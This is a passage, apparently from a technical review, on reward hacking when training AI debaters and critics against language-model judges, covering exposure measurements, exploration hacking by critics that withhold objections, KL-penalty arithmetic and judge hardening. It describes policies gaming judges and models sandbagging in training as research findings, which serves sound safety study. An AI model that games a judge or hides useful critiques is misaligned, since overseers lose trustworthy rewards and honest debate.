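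A faster search may also reach the reward's flaws sooner. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) says that gradient-based optimization is generally more efficient but carries a higher risk of reward hacking. The reason Tighkhorshid and colleagues give is that direct backpropagation follows the reward model's gradient exactly, including in directions that raise the score without improving the image, whereas reinforcement learning follows it only on average over the policy's random samples. If one in 10,000 small variations on an output scores 1 and the others score 0, a gradient search may find that one, but that variation raises the average score by only 0.0001.

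Tighkhorshid and colleagues also ran one of the closest things to a controlled comparison. They trained image generators to produce in a few steps what a teacher model produces in many, with a reward for resembling the teacher's finished image. The reward came from either one frozen image encoder or four. For each reward, they trained one generator by reinforcement learning and another by direct backpropagation, with the same starting weights and budget. They measured quality by FID, a distance between generated and real images, so lower is better.

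| Training data and reward | Direct backpropagation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, one encoder | 21.72 | 18.84 |
| ImageNet, four encoders | 19.76 | 18.60 |
| COCO, one encoder | 31.82 | 27.42 |
| COCO, four encoders | 29.56 | 26.36 |

Reinforcement learning did better in all four comparisons, although the gap for four encoders on ImageNet is smaller than the variation between runs. The backpropagation runs also used a deterministic sampler and carried the gradient back through only some of the steps. The results are consistent with the idea that noisy updates are less likely to exploit a reward's narrow flaws, but they don't separate that effect from these other differences. Also consistent with this idea, *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that reward models tend to be least robust where their scores change most sharply, and that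 training with gradients from a smoothed version of the reward model reduces reward hacking.

Reinforcement learning can still over-optimize a reward. When Tighkhorshid and colleagues kept training a generator past its budget of 20 epochs, the reward stayed high while the images got worse, and by epoch 35 the images had structured artifacts that the reward did not penalize. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that generators trained by reinforcement learning consistently exploited a wide range of rewards. *GDRO* (2026) describes two examples from a popular algorithm that uses only scores. A generator rewarded for legible text began to write it in giant letters and lost other detail, and one rewarded for placing the right objects in a scene drifted towards flat drawings. Both problems got worse as the reward rose. These exploits are broad and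 easy to see, like the long critiques in Kenton and colleagues' early runs.

A search with scores alone can find some flaws that a gradient attack misses, because a gradient attack has nothing to follow where the reward is flat or jumps between fixed values. Tighkhorshid and colleagues added a reward for small JPEG files, which has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, and reinforcement learning still pushed the generator towards images with large, dark, uniform areas. A debate judge is often part of a larger system that counts votes, cuts off long answers or extracts a verdict from text. Reinforcement learning can exploit flaws in any of these steps, but an attack on the judge's gradients would miss them.

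The speed advantage of gradients also depends on how the algorithm without them uses the scores. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) compared a gradient estimated from differences in score with the true reward gradient on the same generator. The two performed about equally well, and both beat a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Text may not allow such clean comparisons between nearby outputs, but in image generation much of the gap evidently came from how the algorithm used the scores. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning with scores alone can also discover non-linguistic inputs that leading reward models overrate, so a lack of gradients slows a search but does not limit what it can find.

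## Which exploits a policy samples often enough to learn

Training can reward an output only if the policy produces it. Suppose a judge would give full marks to a wrong argument that the debater would write once in a billion debates. A run of 51,200 debates will almost certainly not contain that argument, so training will not reinforce it. Attack research can measure how often a judge accepts a pattern, but it usually doesn't measure how often a policy would write it unprompted.

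### Measuring exposure before training

Lyu and colleagues express exposure, the product of these two rates, as the number of rewards a pattern should earn per training step at the start of a run. Their policy wrote 256 responses per step, so a pattern that made up 4% of its responses, and that the judge accepted 63% of the time, would earn:

256 × 0.04 × 0.63 ≈ 6.5 rewards per step

Without encouragement, the policy hardly ever wrote such things. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the starting model matched any of the study's 14 patterns of empty or irrelevant answer. Even if a judge accepted every one, they would earn:

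256 × 19 ÷ 174,760 ≈ 0.03 rewards per step

That is about eight rewards in a 300-step run. In the main experiment, each pattern that policies learned to exploit had first been rewarded between 234 and 804 times. Lyu and colleagues had to raise the propensities themselves to see any exploitation.

The researchers took 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers, replaced some of them with examples of the patterns, and fine-tuned the policy on the result. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these doses across three versions of the policy so that each pattern appeared once at each dose. A judge's false-positive rate for a pattern doesn't depend on the dose, so this design varied the policy's propensity to produce the pattern while holding that rate fixed. They then sampled each version thousands of times to measure the propensities, and recorded their predictions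 before training began.

The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained without a KL penalty. The judge compared each of the policy's answers with a reference answer. Of the 36 main runs, 24 paired four judges with hard and easy problems, nine tested three more judges on hard problems, and three used a policy without the seeded patterns. For each pattern, Lyu and colleagues measured the share of test outputs that showed the pattern, were wrong and fooled the judge. They counted the pattern as exploited once that share had risen by at least five percentage points at two evaluations in a row.

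In all 12 runs with exploitation, the first pattern the policy learned was the one with the highest exposure, even in the six where another pattern had a higher false-positive rate. That pattern had the highest propensity in only two runs. In five runs it had neither the highest propensity nor the highest false-positive rate, and only the product of the two identified it. Exposure also predicted the step at which exploitation began much better than the false-positive rate did (rank correlation −0.84). The policy learned no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 rewards per step in these runs.

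Exposure also explains why the more accurate of two related judges fared worse in training, the puzzle that prompted the study. That judge, which was fine-tuned from the other, accepted two of the patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. With the original judge, the highest exposure passed 1.92 in only one of the three hard-problem runs, and the policy exploited the judge only in that run.

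False-positive rates are still informative on their own. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, if we pick at random one pattern that a policy exploited and one that it didn't, exposure ranks the exploited pattern higher about 97% of the time. The false-positive rate alone does so 94% of the time, and propensity alone 85%. These figures probably overstate how well attack results predict what a policy will exploit, because the false-positive rate alone predicts less well when propensities vary more. The seeded doses differed by a factor of about 13, while natural propensities can differ by many orders of magnitude.

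The seeded patterns together replaced a large share of the fine-tuning examples, about a quarter, so Lyu and colleagues did six more runs with only two patterns each, making up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. In each pair, the policy more often wrote the pattern that the judge accepted less often. The table gives one run for each pair.

| Judge | Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure (rewards per step) | Exploited first? |
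|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | Written more often | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes |
| | Accepted more often | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Written more often | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Yes |
| | Accepted more often | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | No |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | Written more often | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |
| | Accepted more often | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes |

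The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six runs. Exploitation began within the predicted window each time, but earlier than the central estimate, at 62% to 73% of that step. A developer who used this method to decide when to start watching a run should allow for exploitation beginning early.

### Why hard problems matter

All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems, which the starting model had solved only once or twice in eight tries. Early in training, the judges accepted the same share of patterned responses, 14.7%, on hard and easy problems, but each reward moved the policy more on the hard ones.

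In a group of eight responses where the judge accepts a fraction q, an accepted response has this advantage:

advantage = √(7(1 − q) ÷ 8q)

An accepted response has an advantage of about 2.5 if the judge accepts one response in eight, and about 0.35 if it accepts seven in eight. In the first ten steps, the judges that could be fooled accepted about a fifth of all responses on hard problems and nearly two-thirds on easy ones, so an accepted exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on a hard problem as on an easy one.

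To be learned, an exploit also has to do better than the policy's ordinary answers. On easy problems, a pattern that the judge accepts 63% of the time does about as well as a normal attempt, so training does little to reinforce it. On hard problems, the same pattern does three times as well as a normal attempt. When Lyu and colleagues adjusted exposure for this difference, it separated exploited patterns from the rest slightly better.

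In a debate, a critic facing a correct solution is in much the same position as a policy facing a hard problem, because a misleading objection that works may be the only critique in its group to score well. This is an inference from the formula, and Lyu and colleagues' experiment included no critics. It suggests that developers should measure exposure separately for the two roles, and separately for correct and incorrect proposals.

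### Patches and later takeovers

If a developer finds and patches the judge's worst weakness, the policy may still learn the same exploit. Lyu and colleagues simulated patches by repeating four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy's first exploit was the same as without the patch. In the other two, they blocked the original first exploit, and the policy found another only 10 and 20 steps later than it had found the original. Exposure predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none.

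The prediction failed because the pattern with the highest remaining exposure had almost no advantage over the policy's ordinary answers. Its false-positive rate was 30%, but the judge already accepted 26% of ordinary answers, so the pattern never became more common. The pattern ranked third by exposure quickly became more common instead.

Exposure predicts only the first exploit, because the policy changes once that exploit spreads. In three of the four two-pattern runs where the less accepted pattern spread first, the more accepted one began to spread 10, 20 and 130 steps later and had replaced it by the end of training. An exploit competes with ordinary answers at first, but once it fills most of a group, another pattern can spread only if the judge accepts it more often. In the fourth run, the more accepted pattern had disappeared from the policy's outputs by then, so it couldn't take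 over.

As training continues, attack results may therefore become a better guide to what debaters learn. An attack search looks for the patterns the judge accepts most often, and long training moves the policy toward the same patterns, as long as it still samples them. Early in training, the policy's existing tendencies matter more.

### Exploits that nobody seeded

These experiments were limited to a single policy with 1.5 billion weights, runs of 300 steps and 14 patterns that researchers already knew about. The judges had a reference answer to compare with, which a debate judge would not have. Against the judge that was easiest to fool, the policy ended up exploiting it in all three runs with seeded patterns, but in none of the three matching runs without seeding.

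An ordinary policy can also find such crude exploits. Zhao and colleagues discovered the weakness described in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* when one of their training runs collapsed into exploiting it, though nobody had seeded the exploit. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with four attempts at each and a small KL penalty, and using the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 separate questions, about 94% of the trained model's answers consisted of the same stock opening phrase with no solution after it, and the judge accepted about 90% of the model's answers. The static tests of other judges came after training had exposed the exploit.

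At the natural rate that Lyu and colleagues measured, only about 13 of the run's 120,000 attempts would have matched any of their patterns. Zhao and colleagues' model probably produced the exploit much more often from the start. It was a pretrained model without the instruction tuning that Lyu and colleagues' policy had, and the phrase it settled on is an ordinary way to begin a solution, so it only had to begin as usual and then stop. The rate measured on one model may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on another, even for the same exploit and similar questions.

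Larger runs also sample rarer outputs. If patterned responses occurred at Lyu and colleagues' natural rate, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million episodes would include nearly 600 of them. That number is within the range that came before exploitation in Lyu and colleagues' runs. The comparison is loose because those responses would be spread over 14 patterns, and each response has less influence on the update in a larger batch.

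Training can also reach behavior that the starting policy would practically never produce, if each update moves the policy a little closer to it. Suppose a critic's arguments average 200 words, with a standard deviation of 50. A critique of 500 words or more is at least six standard deviations above the average, so the critic would write one about once in a billion tries. If the judge prefers longer critiques, training gradually raises the average. Once the average reaches 350 words, about one critique in 740 has 500 words or more. Sampling many critiques from the starting model and picking the judge's favorites could have revealed the preference for length, but it would not have revealed this exploit at its full strength.

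A policy can learn an exploit this way only if the judge rewards the intermediate steps. A judge that prefers length, confidence or a certain tone does reward them, whereas an arbitrary string has no effect if one token is wrong. If attack research finds that a judge has such a preference, the fact that the policy rarely produces the extreme version at the start of training is only weak evidence that it won't learn to.

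### Honest arguments have to be sampled too

The same limit applies to good arguments. If a critic never writes the objection that would expose a false claim, the objection can't earn any reward, however convincing the judge would have found it.

A critic could also withhold an objection on purpose. This would be exploration hacking, in which a model avoids some behavior during training so that training cannot reinforce it. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* names debaters and critics as an important case, since they could assign very low probability to useful critiques and leave the overseer with less help than expected. Its main remedy is to train critics on flaws that people have planted or already know about. This might not bring out objections that no human could have found, which are the ones debate most needs.

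Brown, Kirch and colleagues (2026) built a simple version of the problem. A model with fixed weights answered multiple-choice questions and lied on half of them. A critic based on Llama 3.1 8B had to agree or disagree with each answer. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the critic to defer to the liar on health questions while staying capable on other subjects. They used only questions that the critic could answer correctly when asked directly, so it had the knowledge to catch every lie. The fine-tuned critic caught 8% of lies about health, while the original model caught 56%.

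They then trained critics against judges of different strength. Catching a lie always earned a reward of 1. If the critic deferred to a lie about health, a judge of strength c gave it 0 with probability c and 1 otherwise, so deferring earned 1 − c on average. Honest criticism was therefore the best policy under every judge. But at the start, the critic deferred to 92% of these lies and caught only 8%. With c = 0.1, deferring earned 0.9 on average, almost as much as catching the lie, so the critic got about ten times as much total reward from deferring as from catching lies (0.92 × 0.9 = 0.83 per lie, against 0.08).

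After 6,380 training steps, these critics still lagged behind critics that had never learned to defer, and the gap was larger for weaker judges. Recovery was slow even under a perfect judge. The critic's detection rate rose from 58% to 64% to 74% over the last three evaluations, while the comparison critic had levelled off near 90% much earlier. Results were slightly worse with two language models as judges than with artificial judges that caught deferral equally often. Brown and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a language model may repeatedly miss the same lies, leaving the critic a stable set of questions on which it could always defer safely.

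The training algorithm also helped the critic. If a critic catches 8% of lies, about half of all groups of eight responses will contain no successful catch (0.92⁸ ≈ 0.51). Under a perfect judge, every response in those groups would score zero, and the usual group-relative algorithm would learn nothing from them. Brown and colleagues used a variant that still learns from such groups, so the critic might have learned more slowly with the usual one.

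In this experiment, a weaker judge both lowers the average penalty for deferring and makes the reward noisier. Brown and colleagues think the lower penalty probably matters more, but their results can't separate the two effects. A trained habit was enough to hold back the critic's honest criticism for thousands of steps, even though the critic had no goal of its own to protect.

### When training on other topics doesn't help

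Brown and colleagues' second experiment was closer to full debate training. Two copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B debated multiple-choice questions, starting from a version trained to answer everything incorrectly. The researchers prompted the debaters to keep underperforming on health questions and to answer normally on everything else. Accuracy recovered well on other subjects but much more slowly on health, and longer debates slowed the recovery on health further. Extra turns don't always do harm, though. Kenton and colleagues found that adding a rebuttal turn partly made up for a weaker judge.

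The debaters were bad at exploration hacking, although the slow recovery made it look successful. They agreed with each other less on health questions than on other subjects, which is evidence against collusion, and the judges usually penalized their attempts to underperform. The choice of judge made little difference.

The cause was that learning on other subjects had stopped carrying over to health. Only about 14% of the training questions were about health, or roughly 18 of the 128 debates in each step. Such a small share normally wouldn't matter. When Brown and colleagues removed the instruction to underperform and trained only on other subjects, health accuracy recovered almost as well. With the instruction in place, training on other subjects barely improved health accuracy. When half of the questions were about health, both groups recovered at the same rate. Brown and colleagues call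 this breakdown generalization splitting, but caution that it may not be the best explanation.

A companion post by Brown, Kirch and colleagues lists five conditions for reinforcement learning to remove a behavior. Training must include situations that bring the behavior out, the policy must depart from it at least occasionally, the departure must change the reward, the change in reward must produce an update, and the update must carry over to other inputs. The behavior can survive if any of these conditions fails, and ordinary flaws in the training set-up can cause that without any strategy on the model's part. The locked critics seldom departed from their habit and gained little when they did. In the debates, the departures happened and the judges rewarded them, but the updates didn't carry over to other inputs.

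However, some evidence suggests that training can easily restore abilities a model withholds. Redwood Research describes experiments on models trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Training on a few good demonstrations usually restored their performance, even on rather different tasks, and reinforcement learning restored it with a reasonable number of samples. If withheld abilities come back this easily, a debater would have to be very consistent to keep hiding an argument, since training could reinforce any slip. But these models were not pursuing a goal by underperforming, and they recovered too slowly to suggest that a single slip would end the hiding.

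### Why the debate safety case needs exploration guarantees

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. Two of its claims are that debate training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, meaning that neither could do much better with any other policy, and that at such an equilibrium the agent gives correct answers nearly all the time.

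Training can stop improving without reaching equilibrium. Suppose Alice makes a false claim, and Bob has an objection that would win the debate but almost never writes it. Alice keeps winning, Bob's updates never make the objection more likely, and both reward curves flatten out. A developer watching the curves couldn't distinguish this run from one in which Bob had no good objection. The argument that honesty wins at equilibrium doesn't apply here, because the debaters haven't reached it.

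Buhl and colleagues therefore require exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the models aren't missing high-reward strategies they haven't tried. They don't yet know how to obtain these guarantees robustly, and call this a major gap in the sketch. One idea is to train a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. Another is to hold Alice's policy fixed and keep training Bob. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she was already playing well. But further training can't reinforce a reply that Bob never samples, so a persistent gap in his exploration would make Alice look stronger than she is.

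Buhl and colleagues argue that exploration hacking is the most likely reason for training to converge to the wrong policy, but they describe this as mostly a hunch. They have no good evidence to rule out training getting stuck for ordinary reasons. It makes little difference to the judge whether Bob is hiding the objection or has never come across it.

Exploration guarantees would also make a flawed judge more dangerous. Buhl and colleagues note that more exploration does not necessarily lead to better outcomes if the reward function is bad. A debater that has tried every kind of high-scoring argument has tried those that score well because the judge is wrong. Limited exploration is one of the main reasons to expect a trained debater to miss exploits that an attack search would find, and a developer who follows this safety case would be trying to remove that protection.

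## What a KL penalty charges for an exploit

A policy that samples an exploit and earns a reward for it may still not adopt it, because the training objective can include a KL penalty for departing from a reference model. The penalty comes from control theory, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) dates its use in fine-tuning language models to 2019. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it is meant to keep a policy from exploiting errors in a learned reward. Attack searches usually don't include such a penalty, which is another reason to think that attack results overstate the risk from trained debaters. How much the penalty protects against an exploit depends on its size and on how likely the reference model was to produce that exploit.

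### The best policy under the penalty

For a single question, the KL divergence of a policy π from a reference model π₀ is:

KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) ÷ π₀(y))

The sum runs over all possible outputs y, and natural logarithms give a result in nats. Suppose the reference model opens 1% of its critiques with a compliment. A policy that opens all of them that way, and changes nothing else, has a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats. Training code can't sum over every possible output, so it estimates the divergence from sampled outputs. It typically applies the penalty at each token, while the judge's score arrives only at the end.

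Training tries to maximize the average score minus β times the divergence. The best possible policy has a simple form:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(J(y)/β) ÷ Z

Here J(y) is the judge's score for y, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, solve the formula for π₀ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes:

E[J] − β · KL(π, π₀) = β · log Z − β · KL(π, π\*)

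The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π\*.

The best policy is therefore the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by score. A language model gives every string some probability, however small, so the penalty never rules out an exploit, but it is larger for exploits that the reference model is less likely to produce.

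### When an exploit pays for itself

Suppose the reference model produces an exploit with probability p, and the exploit scores Δ more than anything else the policy could write. Under the best policy, the odds of the exploit are:

p ÷ (1 − p) × exp(Δ/β)

The exploit makes up more than half of the outputs once these odds pass 1. For a rare exploit, that happens when:

Δ/β > log(1/p)

With a gain of 0.5 and β = 0.05, the left side is 10 nats. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, the gain outweighs the KL penalty for any exploit that the reference model produces at least once in 22,000 outputs. An exploit's final share of outputs changes gradually around that threshold. An exploit that starts at one in 1,000 outputs would grow to 96%, and one that starts at one in a million would grow to about 2%.

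If a judge's score lies between 0 and 1, no output can gain more than 1 in reward, which limits how much more likely training can make it. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) derives the limit for rewards of 0 or 1, where no output can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as under the reference model. This limit is very loose at the values of β that researchers use. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value for training with checkable rewards and describes 1 as far above normal practice. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used 0.001 for training on grade-school mathematics.

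| β | Nats that a gain of 0.5 pays for | Rarest exploit that can take over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | About 38% of outputs |
| 0.1 | 5 | 1 in 150 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.04 | 12.5 | 1 in 270,000 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 1 in 10²¹⁷ |

In a run of 51,200 debates, a policy would sample an exploit with a starting probability of one in 22,000 about twice. At β = 0.05, the penalty therefore rules out roughly the same exploits as the limits of exploration do. At β = 0.001, the penalty hardly matters. Learning to produce an arbitrary 20-token string would add about 208 nats of KL, and a gain of 0.5 would easily outweigh the resulting penalty, but the policy would never sample the string.

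The rule compares the exploit with the best alternative, which may be an honest answer. Suppose half of the reference model's answers to a question are correct and score 1, while the rest score 0. An exploit that always scores 1 gains 0.5 over the average, but the policy could gain just as much by giving only the correct answers, which requires a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.7 nats. A rare exploit requires a larger divergence for the same gain, so it is worth using only where honest outputs can't score well, as when a critic faces a correct solution.

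Actual training can still lead to the exploit, because the formula assumes that training can adjust the probability of every output separately. One of the policies that Lyu and colleagues trained learned an empty pattern that initially appeared in about 2% of its responses and that the judge accepted 61% of the time. The model they started from solved about 17% of the same hard problems, and judges seldom reject correct answers. Correct answers were therefore both more common at the start and better rewarded, so the formula favors them with or without a penalty. Training may have reinforced the pattern anyway because learning to convince a judge carries over to new questions more easily than learning to solve them, as Kenton and colleagues found. They suggest that a judge's errors may be much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific.

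### Rewards with extreme values

The rule above depends on the judge's score having a limited range. Many reward models can in principle give a score of any size, and Kwa and colleagues asked in 2024 what happens in that case. They were interested in the tail of the score distribution, meaning how quickly extreme scores become rare.

Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than every exponential function of x. They proved that if the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small divergence from the reference model. The policy in their proof raises the probability of a reward above t to c/t, for some constant c. This adds about c to the average reward, because the policy gets a reward of at least t in a fraction c/t of cases. The divergence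 is at most about (c/t) · log(1/P), where P is the original probability of a reward above t. With a heavy tail, this bound shrinks towards zero as t grows.

Suppose c = 10 and the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³, a heavy tail. Getting rewards above 1,000 in 1% of outputs then requires a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. Getting rewards above a million in one output per 100,000 adds just as much to the average reward but requires only 0.0003 nats. If the probability is instead e^(−t), a light tail, both cases require about 10 nats.

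If the extreme rewards come from errors in the reward model, such a policy may be no more useful than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They produced an example with a model of 1 billion weights by adding an artificial heavy-tailed error to its reward, based on how often the word "the" appeared. The training software adjusted the penalty to keep the divergence near a target, but the reward still passed a billion and the model's text filled with "the".

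Light tails are much safer, because a policy with a small divergence can then gain only a little reward. Kwa and colleagues' theory implies that if usefulness has no upper limit, and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it, weakening the penalty makes the best policy more and more useful. They acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice. It would fail if a debate judge overrated confident arguments and confidence made the arguments worse.

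To find out which case applied, they measured two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion weights. Both models are now old, so the measurements are mainly of historical interest. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, though one was ambiguous. Random sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so they also ran the gradient-guided token search described earlier.

The best string from that search had a log-probability of −1,339.70 under the chat model that served as the reference. That is about 10 nats for each of its 133 tokens, nearly as improbable as tokens picked at random. A policy that used the string 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like the chat model would have a divergence of:

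0.01 × (1,339.70 − log 100) ≈ 13.35 nats

The paper gives the gain in average reward as 0.0257, but its rewards of 2.2377 for the string and 0.3329 for the chat model give 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.0190. The printed gain would be right if the chat model's average were −0.3329, so either the gain or that average is probably a misprint. Either gain is tiny for a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. With the same divergence, a policy could instead produce only the best one in 630,000 of the chat model's own outputs.

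Most debate judges give a verdict or a share of votes, so their scores are bounded. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. With scores between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in average score to √(KL/2), so a gain of 0.5 requires a KL divergence of at least 0.5 nats. An exploit that raises the average score by 0.1 has to appear in at least 10% of debates. Someone reading 50 transcripts would almost certainly see it, but might not recognise it.

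A bounded score removes the danger of rare outputs with enormous rewards. But it doesn't make the KL penalty large for common exploits, so a debater could still learn a habit that wins somewhat more often than honest argument does.

### Fluent exploits are cheap

The KL penalty depends on how improbable an output is under the reference model, regardless of whether the output is true. If the reference model already makes a certain kind of misleading objection in one critique out of 50, a critic that always makes it incurs a KL divergence of log 50, or 3.9 nats. At β = 0.04, this lowers the reward by 0.16. The wording can vary from one critique to the next, because the penalty depends on how common that kind of objection is, not on the probability of any particular text. The string that Kwa and colleagues found incurred a large penalty because only that exact sequence of tokens would work.

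A policy can also get higher scores from the judge through selection. Suppose it behaved as if it drafted 16 critiques with the reference model and submitted the one the judge scored highest. According to a bound in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, its divergence from the reference model would be at most log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8 nats. At β = 0.04, the penalty would be at most about 0.07, and every critique would be one that the reference model might have written. If the judge overrates certain fluent but false arguments, this kind of selection will favor them.

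*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured how far policies move before they fool a judge. Policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights solved grade-school math problems, and frozen judges scored the solutions without seeing the correct answers. There was no KL penalty. Wang recorded the divergence when a judge accepted 30% of the wrong answers it would have rejected at the start. The divergence was 5.0 to 7.3 nats per answer for the smaller policy with a 3-billion-weight judge. For the larger policy with a 7-billion-weight judge, it was 13.5 to 15.8 nats in the two runs with that measurement.

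At β = 0.001, even a divergence of 15.8 nats would reduce the reward by less than 0.02. At β = 0.04, the penalty would be 0.20 to 0.29 for the weaker judge and 0.54 to 0.63 for the stronger one, which might be enough to discourage the exploits. These figures probably overstate the penalty that the exploits would incur, because the policies had no incentive to limit their divergence and some of it had nothing to do with fooling the judge. For instance, in the runs that Wang checked, the policies' random samples also became more like their single most likely answers.

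The answers that fooled the judges were mostly ordinary wrong solutions. Of the 220 that Wang examined, 127 had their first error in the plan for solving the problem, 54 in the arithmetic and 28 in reading the question. In one, every step was correct until the last sum. The smaller policy had moved by 5 to 7 nats for an answer of roughly 130 tokens, or about 0.05 nats per token, compared with 10 nats per token for the string from the gradient search.

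In a longer debate, a debater can lower the KL divergence further by spreading a change over more choices. Suppose a debater has 100 chances to choose between a neutral phrase and a confident one, and the reference model picks the confident one half the time. To add ten confident phrases on average, the debater could always choose the confident phrase in 20 places, which would produce a KL divergence of 13.9 nats. Raising the probability from 50% to 60% in all 100 places would add the same number of phrases with a divergence of only 2.0 nats. If the ten extra phrases were spread over 400 places, the divergence would be 0.5 nats.

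Spreading an exploit over many small shifts away from the reference model reduces the KL penalty, because the penalty for a small shift grows with the square of its size, while its effect grows only in proportion. If the judge responds to the overall tone of a debate, a debater can change that tone a great deal without any sentence looking unusual. Spreading doesn't help if the exploit depends on one claim that the reference model is unlikely to make, since the debater incurs the penalty for that claim wherever it appears. An obfuscated argument could be either kind of exploit, depending on how likely the reference model is to write its steps.

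### Training with a weaker penalty, or none

Some training runs have no penalty, including those of Lyu and colleagues and Wang. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, starts with β = 0.005, lowers it to 0.001 after 40 steps and removes the penalty after 80. The practice in debate runs is unclear. Brown and colleagues list the main parts of their training algorithm for self-play debates, and a KL penalty is not among them. Kenton and colleagues do not spell out their algorithm's objective. These are all research runs, and frontier developers may do something different.

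Without a KL penalty, the policy is no longer penalized for improbable outputs, but its outputs can also become less varied. In a *ReToolSQL* run without a penalty, the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps. The run with the decaying penalty stayed more varied and kept improving for longer. In a debate, extra variety would give the policy more chances to find both honest rebuttals and judge exploits, so a small penalty could lead a debater to an exploit it would otherwise have missed.

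The choice of reference model matters too. *Target Policy Optimization* notes that some versions of group relative policy optimization measure divergence from a recent copy of the policy instead of the original model. The penalty then ignores any changes made before that copy. If training reached the best policy under the penalty, adopted it as the new reference and repeated the process once, the result would be the same as halving β. With the earlier gain of 0.5 and β = 0.05, the rarest exploit worth learning under the penalty would go from one in 22,000 to one in 485 million.

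Even with a fixed reference, the usual code may not apply the penalty that the objective describes. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared four common ways to implement it. Only one, subtracting the sampled log-ratio from the reward, gave the right gradient on average. Another had an average gradient of zero, so it added noise but no penalty. The version that group relative policy optimization made popular adds a different estimate directly to the training loss. It was stable in the paper's experiments, but its gradient is biased, so it does not optimize the stated objective.

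The bias matters especially for rare exploits. Shah and colleagues' formula implies that the popular version pulls a token's probability back according to the difference between the policy's probability and the reference model's, whereas the intended penalty depends on their ratio. If the policy now writes a token half the time, the pull is almost the same whether the reference model wrote it once in 100 times or once in a million. The intended penalty would be 3.9 nats per use in the first case and 13.1 in the second.

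The algorithm also divides the rewards, but not the penalty, by the group standard deviation. If only one response in eight wins, as often happens on hard questions, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the reward counts about three times as much relative to the penalty as the stated β implies. A debater trained this way would face little extra penalty for the improbable strings that gradient attacks find, and would avoid them mainly because it almost never samples them.

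## Whether judges hardened against attacks resist trained policies

Gradients, exploration and KL penalties are all reasons to expect attack searches and training to find different exploits. A more direct test is to run an attack search on a judge, retrain the judge to reject what the search finds, and then train one policy against the original judge and another against the hardened one. If the search finds the exploits that training would have found, the second policy should exploit its judge less than the first does.

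### What the test can show

If hardening a judge against attacks helps it resist trained policies, developers have a good reason to do it. But that success is weaker evidence that attack search and reinforcement learning find the same exploits, because retraining a judge on bad answers changes more than its response to those answers. The judge may become warier of strange text in general, or more accurate. Hardening might therefore protect the judge against fluent exploits even if the attack found only gibberish that no policy would write.

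A hardened judge's failure against a trained policy is also hard to interpret. Suppose training could reach ten exploits, and the attack finds the one that training would have learned first. After hardening, the policy learns another one. The attack predicted the first exploit correctly, but hardening only delayed exploitation. The length of the delay depends on the next exploit's exposure. In the runs by Lyu and colleagues, the step at which exploitation began was close to inversely proportional to exposure, so if hardening closes an exploit that earns six rewards per step and the next one earns four, exploitation should begin after about 1.5 times as many steps.

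A better experiment would retrain three copies of the same judge, one on answers found by the attack, one on bad answers that never fooled the judge, and one on exploits found in a real training run. Existing studies each cover part of this comparison.

### Retraining on an adversarial policy's outputs

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, attacked reward models. Their attacker was a language model trained by reinforcement learning, so it used the target's scores but not its gradients. Its reward for a response was:

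R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ is above a threshold, and R₁ − C otherwise

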